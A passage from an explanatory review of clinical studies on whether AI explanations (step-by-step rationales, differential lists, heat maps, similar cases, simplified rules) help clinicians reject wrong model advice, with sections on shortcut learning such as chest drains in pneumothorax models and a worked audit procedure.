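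Rationales may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without advice. The improvement held when the model was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the correlation. A physician who is less confident when her answer is wrong can order a test or refer the patient, so this could matter even if her diagnoses are no more accurate. The result again depends on only about 25 people and needs to be repeated.

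The researchers also chose images so that the model would be right about 79% of the time in the physicians' study. On the full test data for the four main diseases, its balanced accuracy, which gives each disease equal weight, was 47.8%. Clinicians using this model would get far more wrong advice than the participants did.

### Step-by-step rationales in radiology

The other experiment recorded how often clinicians followed wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* challenge series. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses. They had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience.

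The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

- a standard output, which gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possibilities in order of likelihood with a short reason for each
- a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis, which the paper calls a chain-of-thought explanation.

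Radiologists with the step-by-step rationale were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also right 7.2 points more often than the standard group, though that interval nearly includes zero (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The table gives the results relevant to that claim.

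| | Standard output | Step-by-step rationale | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 23 | 30 |
| Model's diagnosis right | 75% | 80% | 65% (first in the list) |
| Gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
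| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | No such cases | 63.3% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% | 80.0% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the standard output 30.6% of the time. If step-by-step reasoning had helped them detect errors, they should have followed the wrong step-by-step advice clearly less often. Both groups followed right advice about three times as often as wrong advice, so a radiologist's agreement was equally strong evidence that the advice was right in either format.

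These rates also come from very few cases. The step-by-step advice was wrong for four of the 20 cases. With 23 radiologists, that makes 92 answers, and 28 of them would give 30.4%. For the standard output, 30.6% corresponds to 22 of 72 answers, covering three cases. The wrong diagnoses may have been for different patients in each group, or more convincing in one group than the other, so even a large difference between the groups would have been hard to attribute to the format.

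If error detection did not improve, part of the 7.2-point advantage may instead come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 answered 16 of the 20 cases correctly with the step-by-step prompt and 15 with the standard one. One more correct answer would raise the score of a radiologist who copies every answer by 5 points, and the score of one who might have solved that case unaided by somewhat less. The extra correct answer may have been luck, since a difference of one case is far from statistically significant.

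The groups received noticeably different advice even for the same patient. One woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with tumours in her liver and bones. The step-by-step output correctly named melanoma of the eye. The differential diagnosis put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma among its five possibilities, so a radiologist who saw it had to think of the right answer without help.

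A larger part of the advantage may come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained errors, 94.0% of answers followed the step-by-step advice, compared with 81.2% for the standard output. This raised accuracy, but careful checking of the reasoning would have made radiologists less likely to follow advice with a flawed explanation. They followed the step-by-step advice slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect than when it was correct. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the images and disregarded the text, or the length of the text may have reassured them.

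Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to account for differences in whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step rationale as with the standard output. This supports a real effect of the format, though the model cannot fully correct for the two formats having errors in different patients' cases.

The other check included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step rationales, 89.6% with the standard output and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. The researchers found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check leaves out the cases in which the advice probably mattered most,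 so it doesn't prove that the format had no effect.

The published rates measure how often radiologists rejected wrong advice but not how often they then found the right diagnosis, so a real benefit could also have gone unrecorded. A detailed rationale might list findings that help a radiologist reach a different conclusion from the model's. Any such benefit was limited, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The radiologists must therefore have lost more correct answers by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

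The "standard output" also included some explanation. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step rationale, and in the published example it cited the eye mass and the tumours elsewhere. So the experiment mainly compared a short rationale with a long one. In the same example, the step-by-step output gives its diagnosis in the first sentence, so the reasons that follow cannot have determined it.

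### Why did a list of alternatives do so badly?

When the advice was a differential (a list of five possible diagnoses) and the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising because the pathologists who helped design an image search tool had wanted to see other plausible diagnoses as a safeguard. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. They cite earlier research in which people failed to notice what was missing from diagrams of possible causes.

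That account fits the woman with melanoma of the eye, whose true diagnosis was missing from the list. It fits less well with three of the seven cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong, because in those three the right one was second. The short reasons may explain these cases, since GPT-4 argued for its first choice and then explained why each alternative was less likely. A clinician reading such a list sees arguments for the wrong diagnosis and against the right one, whereas a display of similar cases for each diagnosis lets her compare the diagnoses herself.

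The seven errors may also have been unusually plausible. GPT-4 diagnosed some of these patients correctly with another prompt, so its wrong first choices for them were probably close to the correct diagnosis. The experiment gives good reason to be wary of ranked lists with one-sided reasons, but it does not show that listing alternative diagnoses is harmful in general.

### Rationales that use dermatologists' own criteria

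A rationale might work better if it names the signs that specialists already look for and marks where they appear in the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this when telling melanomas from nevi. They trained it on explanations that dermatologists had written for images.

Heat maps show where the program found its evidence but not what the evidence was, which leaves the dermatologist to supply her own reason for the program's answer. The design addresses this weakness by having the program name a feature, so she can dispute that particular sign.

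Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations than when it gave only a prediction. Neither result shows that they rejected more wrong advice. Extra trust is useful if it goes mainly to correct predictions, but in the dermatology experiment with lay people, confidence also rose for wrong answers.

In a follow-up eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the system's predictions and later with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

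The gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Some of it may come from familiarity with the images, because the explanations always came in the later phase. The comparison also combines right and wrong predictions, so the gain could have come from dermatologists following the system more closely.

Eye tracking shows more directly whether people check advice. The dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points when they disagreed with the system and when a lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. It is encouraging that disagreement evidently prompted some further looking, though this could equally reflect confusion. A dermatologist who immediately agrees with a wrong prediction also gets no such prompt to look further.

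### What if only the explanation is wrong?

A clinician who notices a fault in a model's explanation may also reject good advice. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a model that recommends insulin doses rather than making a diagnosis. Its explanation is a ranked list rather than prose. The list gives the ten factors that contributed most to the dose, such as an earlier glucose reading, and shows whether each one raised or lowered it.

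Eight clinicians in China chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. At least a week separated the stages. The error is the average difference between the clinicians' doses and the doses chosen by three specialists.

| Stage | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
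| With the model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With the dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error fell significantly between the first and last stages, but the reduction due to the explanation alone was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. Confidence rose among both junior and senior clinicians, although the senior clinicians' accuracy improved little. Because the stages always came in the same order, practice may explain some of these changes.

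For another ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. Experts confirmed that no item fitted even a rare clinical situation. The shuffled explanations helped the clinicians less and sometimes made them do worse, and junior clinicians were the worst affected.

He and colleagues take this result as a warning about low-quality explanations. It also suggests that the clinicians read the lists, since people who ignored them would have done equally well with shuffled ones. It is sensible to doubt a dose when its explanation is medically absurd, even if the dose is right. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so we can't tell from it whether the junior clinicians chose worse doses, lost confidence in good ones, or became more confident in bad ones.

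The radiologists who followed correct diagnoses despite incorrect explanations seem to have behaved differently, and one likely reason is the type of error. A shuffled list might show high glucose lowering the recommended insulin dose, which contradicts basic knowledge. An error in a fluent step-by-step rationale is easier to miss, and the radiologists could also use the images to confirm the diagnosis independently.

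The researchers refined the insulin study's normal explanations with doctors to match medical knowledge, which raised experts' agreement with the ten listed factors from 58.6% to 80.6%. This changed the explanation method but not the dosing model. If the model sometimes relied on a factor that makes no medical sense, the refined list would be less likely to show it, and a clinician would lose a valid reason to doubt the dose.

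### Examples and rationales together

Few experiments have tested displays that combine cases with written reasons. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) tested one with 113 students who played patients with a digestive complaint. Over six simulated weeks, a pretend diagnostic program's output changed from a suspected parasite to suspected irritable bowel syndrome, and finally to coeliac disease, which was correct.

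One group of students saw no explanation, and the others saw a written rationale, a rationale with charts, or a rationale with examples of similar past patients. After each week, the students rated the program on a seven-point scale. The explanations made little difference at the beginning or the end. In the third and fourth weeks, while the program was noticeably wrong, students who saw rationales with examples were more satisfied and thought the program more accurate than those who saw rationales alone or no explanation. They also trusted it more than the group without explanations did. On most measures, rationales alone did no better than no explanation.

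Alam and Mueller regard this as a benefit, because a patient might otherwise abandon a program that is making the best guess from incomplete evidence. But a patient who has been getting worse for weeks on the wrong diet may be right to seek another opinion. The experiment shows that a past case can make a wrong diagnosis look more accurate to a lay reader, even when the written reason alone does not. The students could not reject the diagnosis, so the experiment did not test whether examples would have stopped them.

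This differs from the mole experiment, in which rationales affected lay people more than similar images did. The students had to judge a story about symptoms, and a past patient with the same story is easy to relate to. Comparing three photographs of moles takes more effort and some knowledge of what to look for. Participants in the mole experiment also had to make a decision, whereas the students only gave ratings. In an earlier experiment with 80 other students, Alam and Mueller found that a tutorial about how the program could make mistakes improved students' understanding of the program afterwards but did not lessen the drop in their satisfaction while it was wrong.

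### What could explain the conflicting results?

Neither of the two large experiments showed that written rationales made clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice than a prediction alone or a short answer did. Their results differ more on whether rationales increased the overall gain in accuracy from advice. Radiologists gained most when advice came with long rationales, while primary care physicians gained least from that format, though chance could explain the difference between formats among the physicians.

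The readers' ability may be one cause. A rationale is easiest to check for someone who could nearly make the diagnosis herself. The radiologists nearly could, since even without help they were right in more than three quarters of the eight cases that the researchers analysed separately. The primary care physicians were right on about one image in nine, so a list of skin findings may have been of little use to many of them. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who will benefit, because a physician outside her specialty may read a rationale much as a lay person does, even if she is more cautious about accepting it.

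The experiments also produced their rationales differently. GPT-4V was used to justify whatever the skin classifier predicted, so each error came with an argument written to support it. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 supplied both the diagnosis and the reasons, and changing the format sometimes changed the diagnosis. The first design isolates the effect of persuasion better, but the second is closer to how a physician would use a chatbot. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both experiments. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but they may also write better arguments for their remaining mistakes, and neither experiment can show the net effect.

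A cleaner test would give every group the same correct and incorrect diagnoses for the same patients and vary only the accompanying text, with one group getting no text. It would record each clinician's answer before and after the advice and report how often clinicians switched to the wrong suggestion. A change in accuracy can't show this when most first answers are wrong, because switching from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy the same.

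### Does it help to answer before seeing the advice?

Recording an unaided answer first may also make clinicians read the advice more critically, because they have already committed to a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues tested this by reversing the order for some participants, who saw the advice with the image, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

The order made no significant difference to accuracy after both rounds. The estimated differences were 0.5 percentage points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, though the interval for physicians runs from about 5 points in one direction to 9 in the other. Showing the advice first increased the share of participants whom the researchers classed as deferential. The average increase among lay people was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the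 group with rationales, but the groups were so small that this is a difference of only a few people. The definition of "deferential" also has the weakness already described.

Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to wrong advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, to avoid anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgments towards it. The concern is reasonable, and a rationale may make anchoring worse, because the clinician reads which features to notice before she has looked for herself.

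Spitzer and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from earlier research on decision support. In that work, suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming their own hypotheses but made little difference afterwards. The two recommendations address different errors, because a physician who has already decided is harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The skin experiment shows how much correct advice physicians can leave unused.

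The better order therefore depends on how often the model is right when the clinician is wrong, and how often the reverse happens. Zewe describes one compromise, in which the clinician enters a diagnosis first and the program then lists other conditions to consider. She would first read the image without the program's influence, then see what she may have missed. The radiologists' experience with ranked lists suggests that such a program should not include arguments against the alternatives it offers.

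## When does a simplified explanation hide the cause of an error?

An explanation can help a clinician reject wrong advice only if it shows her something about what went wrong. Short explanations often leave out details without causing harm. Omissions do the most damage when the model relied on a shortcut, because the clinician may then see medical reasons for an answer that was based on a tube in the image or a scanner setting.

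### Chest drains and pneumothorax

The drain in the pneumothorax example is based on a real fault. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then recorded which test films showed a drain. The table shows how well the network did on each group (a higher AUC is better).

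| Test films | AUC | Positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of model. But 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test data had a drain, so the AUC mostly measured how well the model detected cases that doctors had already treated, which are usually benign, rather than untreated cases, which can be fatal.

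These results alone don't prove that the network used the drains, since pneumothoraces with drains might be easier to see for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Its models gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains even among films labeled as having no pneumothorax, so the difference can't be due only to more obvious disease.

### COVID-19 models and the source of the film

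Early in the pandemic, many developers trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using positive films from one source and negative films from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to see what they had learned. The 408 positive films came from scientific articles and websites, and the negative films came from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the label.

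The models lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positive and negative films from the same Spanish region, and these also did badly on films from other sources.

Heat maps often highlighted the side markers, added arrows and the edges of the image, as well as the lungs. When the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative films, the predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the film also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the models used the patient's position. In this study, the explanations helped to find the cause, but the researchers needed edited films to confirm it.

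Ordinary testing can miss such faults. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so accuracy stays high. Testing at another hospital is better but not enough. Both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets contained the difference in patient positioning, so a model could use it and still do well on outside films.

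### How the cause gets lost

A program that builds its explanations from a fixed list of findings can mention only what is on the list. If the list includes "visible lung edge" but not "chest drain", the program will explain a prediction based on the drain by mentioning the lung, or give no reason. A language model can use words outside such a list but may still leave out the cause, as the tests with planted hints showed.

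Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a heat map cannot show a property such as an image's overall brightness, because brightness has no particular location. Their method tests about 20,000 common English words, plus medical terms. For each word, it finds a matching direction among the model's internal values and measures how much a small step in that direction changes the score. In tests with simple shapes, the results agreed well with the true effects for six of eight pairs of features, but the method failed for the other two, which concerned position, such as left and right. It might therefore miss a shortcut based on where the collarbones are, which a heat map could show.

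Some causes of error have no name because people can't see them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing error rates across recorded categories cannot reveal a problem in the image signal that nobody recorded.

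Listing only the top few factors can also hide the one that tipped the decision. Suppose a model adds up points and reports a pneumothorax at 3.0 or above. A skin fold that looks like a lung edge contributes 1.6 points, a dark area beyond it 1.0 and a chest drain 0.9, for a total of 3.5. A screen that lists the two largest factors leaves out the drain, but the other two total only 2.6, so the model would have given the right answer without it. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations, also warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, so the top factors may not look different when the model is wrong.

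Averaging over patients can hide an important change. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly a model's heat maps concentrated on the chest at the hospital that supplied its training data and at Stanford. The concentration fell for five of the six findings they could compare, but the average over all findings barely changed because the mix of findings differed between the hospitals.

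The quality of explanations can vary between groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a program that grades surgeons' skill. At one hospital, the program's explanations were less reliable for one group of surgeons than for another (0.47 versus 0.54 on a scale up to 1). At a second hospital, they were equally reliable for both groups, and at a third the gap was reversed. Averaging the results across the three hospitals would hide most of these differences.

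Showing similar cases can also hide the cause of an error, because those cases may have the same wrong label as the prediction. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from written reports, and that some films taken after treatment still have positive labels. Suppose a patient has a drain and a fully expanded lung, and the model wrongly reports a pneumothorax. The program retrieves three films that also show a drain and an expanded lung, all labelled "pneumothorax". These labels match the prediction, but they are wrong too. A same-label filter would make this worse by removing any similar films with correct labels.

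### When a rule is more accurate than the model it describes

A simplified explanation's fidelity to the model is also an average over patients. Suppose a model reads 1,000 radiographs and is wrong about 60 of them. A developer summarises the model with a simple rule that reports a pneumothorax if there is a lung edge with no lung markings beyond it. The rule matches the model's answer on 950 radiographs, so its fidelity is 95%.

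All 50 mismatches are errors the model made because of drains. The model reported a pneumothorax in patients who had a drain and an expanded lung, and missed some pneumothoraces in patients without a drain. The rule ignores drains, so it gets these 50 films right. It reproduces only 10 of the model's 60 errors, so its fidelity on the errors is 17%. The table compares this rule with one whose 50 mismatches are spread evenly over the films.

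| | All mismatches on the model's errors | Mismatches spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fidelity | 95% | 95% |
| Fidelity on the 940 correct predictions | 100% | 95% |
| Fidelity on the 60 errors | 17% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the rule | 99% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of the model | 94% | 94% |

A clinician who reads the first rule would reasonably conclude that the model relies on a lung edge and not on equipment. That describes the model's correct results well but not its errors. She would also expect about 10 errors in 1,000 films, when there are 60.

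With only two possible answers, a rule that disagrees with a wrong model must be right, so

accuracy of rule = accuracy of model + (mismatches on errors − mismatches on correct predictions) / number of cases

The first rule's accuracy is 0.94 + (50 − 0)/1,000, or 0.99. A rule that is more accurate than its model therefore disagrees with the model more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. The extra accuracy is a warning that the rule leaves out the cause of some errors, though a developer might present it as a strength. If the rule stays that accurate on new patients, the hospital should consider using it instead of the model.

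Fidelity on the errors is at least 1 − (1 − F)/e, where F is the overall fidelity and e is the model's error rate. Here that minimum is 1 − 0.05/0.06, or 17%, so the example is the worst case. If the model's error rate were 5%, a rule with 95% fidelity might not reproduce any of its errors. Guaranteeing 80% fidelity on the errors of a model that is wrong 6% of the time would require an overall fidelity of at least 98.8%. Calculating fidelity on the errors directly is much easier, although it requires confirmed diagnoses.

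### Can explanations reveal a planted shortcut?

Researchers can test explanations by adding a shortcut to the training data, so that they know what to expect the model to learn. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artefact to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to that class.

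The heat maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one. On hand radiographs, maps from faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from sound models, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur. If the image had no tag, the map could not highlight it, so an engineer who didn't already suspect the tag had little chance of finding it.

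Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on an artefact. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
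|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training cases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected the faulty model. Those who saw influential training cases gave the same median rating in every condition, so the cases may have made them more cautious without helping them tell a faulty model from a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues warn that such cases can even give "illusory confidence". A faulty model tends to select training images with the same artefact, and their labels agree because the artefact appears in only one class.

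*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It measures detection by comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A hospital usually has only one model and no copy without the shortcut, so its staff may not be able to see a difference that researchers can measure.

Results also depend on the explanation method. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained models to detect an enlarged heart on chest radiographs after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted black area to some or all of the positive films. When every positive film had the artefact, the models' AUC was almost perfect on test films with the same pattern. Sun and colleagues then tested six explanation methods on films where the artefact had reversed the prediction.

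The two best methods were SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the score, and Attri-Net, a model that makes its prediction from the maps it displays. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but performed poorly on the bright lines, probably because it divides the image into patches and a small tag fits inside one. Guided Backpropagation, one of the weaker methods, highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not the model relied on it. The experiment had no human participants, so it did not test whether a radiologist would have understood the maps.

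A highlighted artefact is weak evidence of a shortcut unless the explanation method has been shown not to highlight artefacts in models that don't use them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* how large this problem can be. They trained three kinds of model to tell cats from dogs. The training images for the first kind had a faint watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, those for the second had it on half of each, and those for the third had no watermark. The first kind used the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

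All five heat-map methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model. The watermark's presence in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether it had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Clark and colleagues didn't test the version of SHAP that did well in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are compatible.

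Methods based on named concepts can raise false alarms too. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added a picture of a microscope lens to skin images and audited a network trained on images without it. When the lens often appeared with melanoma in the audit data, a standard method attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. That method tests whether the network's internal values contain information about the lens. They may do so simply because the lens is in the image, or because the image shows melanoma, which often appeared with the lens.

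ICON instead divides the variation in those values among the named concepts, the diagnosis and a remainder that none of them explains. It attributed less than 1% to the unused lens. For networks trained with the lens on more and more of the melanomas, the lens's share of the importance rose from about 0% to 43%. A large remainder is a useful sign that the list of concepts may be missing something, but it doesn't show what. The remainder may also be large because the network represents a listed concept in a way that ICON's linear method cannot capture.

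Planted shortcuts are usually cleaner than real ones, so Chapagai and colleagues' study of ordinary errors is a useful complement. They trained two models at one US hospital and tested whether heat maps could identify errors at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were wrong, depending on the model and site. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, assuming that a finding is more likely to be wrong when the map highlights other areas.

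The score for how concentrated a map was on the chest barely helped to detect wrong findings. Adding it to a measure of the model's confidence improved detection by at most 0.011 on the AUC scale. For one model, findings with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi, so a warning system tuned at the first site worked worse at the other. Confidence alone was more useful than the score. In Hanoi, keeping the half of that model's positive findings with the highest confidence reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. A score based on smaller regions might do better, because a map centred on a chest drain would also count as concentrated on the chest.

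### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

Clinicians may still be misled by a model's error when an explanation points to its cause. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomized 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to see a model's predictions with or without heat maps. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each assessed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model.

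One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
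|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy caused by biased models by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The benefit could therefore be moderate, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without a model.

In this case the cause was on the screen but hard to read. A clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia from age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician has to understand what the explanation conveys. A sentence such as "the score is high mainly because the patient appears to be over 80" would have been much easier to understand, but the study did not test written reasons or examples of similar cases.

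### When simplifying helps

A complete explanation can also hide the cause of an error. The mammography model used 398 prototypes for an average prediction, so a shortcut in one of the later comparisons would be as easy to miss as one the program left out. People are more likely to read a short explanation, and some short explanations have clearly exposed shortcuts.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. One of its strong predictors of imminent death turned out to be a visit from a priest. Someone without medical training can see what is wrong with that reason, and that the model might fail in a hospital with different religious customs.

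*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found a similar fault in a model that reads radiology notes. A short list of influential phrases included "chest examination", which the model associated with healthy patients. When a sentence stated that the chest examination "found signs of disease", the model classified it as "no finding". *Attri-Net* (2024) shows one image per diagnosis that summarises the features the model uses. After the researchers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to films of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in the summary for that diagnosis. It was also faintly visible in the summary for fluid in the lungs, although they had not added the tag to films of that condition.

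In all three examples, the summary was drawn from the model's own inputs. A program that chooses from a list of accepted medical reasons could not have mentioned a priest or a room number. A short reason is therefore more likely to expose a shortcut if it can include equipment, markers and hospital routines as well as symptoms. It should also indicate how much it leaves out. In the skin-fold example, "other factors: 0.9 points" would show the clinician that the two listed findings were not enough for the diagnosis. If the reason comes from a simplified rule, developers should report the rule's fidelity on the cases the model got wrong as well as its overall fidelity.

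Similar cases can reveal features that a written rationale leaves out. If the rationale mentions only a lung edge but all the retrieved films contain drains, a radiologist can still notice the drains. The display has to show whole films, including some in which a drain and a pneumothorax do not appear together, such as a patient with a drain and an expanded lung, and an untreated patient with a pneumothorax. If every film shows both, the drain looks like an ordinary part of treatment.

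Comparing groups of cases makes the pattern easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped the pneumothorax films by their embeddings. Drains were present in 17% of the films in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few, a difference that a person comparing the groups would easily notice. The same method did not separate films with and without metal implants in a collection of limb radiographs (29% versus 26%), so it won't find every such difference. Comparing images also can't reveal a cause that people can't see, such as the compression artefact in the bird photographs.

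Once someone has found a shortcut, simplifying the model may be better than simplifying the explanation. Le and colleagues describe how the developers of PIP-Net, one of the prototype networks tested on mammograms, can set a shortcut prototype's weight to zero so that it no longer affects the prediction. Removing the prototype only from the display would make the explanation look more sensible, but the model would still use it.

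## How can an audit team use cases and rationales to find errors?

An audit team can use similar cases and written reasons to look for features that a model's errors may have in common. The team then has to test whether each feature caused errors, because many errors may share a feature that caused none of them.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know why its pneumothorax model sometimes raises a false alarm. The team could proceed as follows:

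1. Confirm the true diagnosis for a random sample of patients, using later scans and treatment records as well as the original label.
2. Draw 100 films at random from the false alarms and 100 from the films that the model correctly called clear.
3. Retrieve the five nearest training cases for each film, without a same-label filter, and save the model's rationale.
4. Shuffle the films and give them to two clinicians, who separately describe each film and its neighbours without knowing the label, the model's answer or its rationale.
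5. Turn the descriptions into a list of features, and group the false alarms that share them.
6. Write down a suspected cause for each group, along with a result that would count against it.
7. Test the suspected cause on films that played no part in suggesting it.

Neither the false alarms nor the correctly cleared films come from patients with a pneumothorax, so a feature that is much more common among the false alarms may have raised the model's score. If the team instead compared the false alarms with correctly detected pneumothoraces, it could easily miss the chest drains, because many patients in that group have drains too.

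The clinicians work without knowing the outcome because anyone who knows that a film is a false alarm will look harder for something odd in it. They use their own words because a checklist might leave out the cause. But free descriptions produce many features. If the team compares 40 of them at the usual 5% significance level, about two will seem to differ by chance, so the last step needs fresh films.

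Suppose the clinicians note a drain in 62 of the 100 false alarms and 9 of the 100 cleared films. To estimate error rates, the team has to scale each group up to its real size, because 62% is the share of false alarms that show a drain, not the share of patients with drains whom the model gets wrong. If the hospital has 10,000 films without a pneumothorax and the model raises a false alarm on 300 of them, then about 186 false alarms and 873 cleared films show a drain. The false-alarm rate is 186/1,059, or 18%, with a drain and 114/8,941, or 1.3%, without one.

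### Testing the suspected cause

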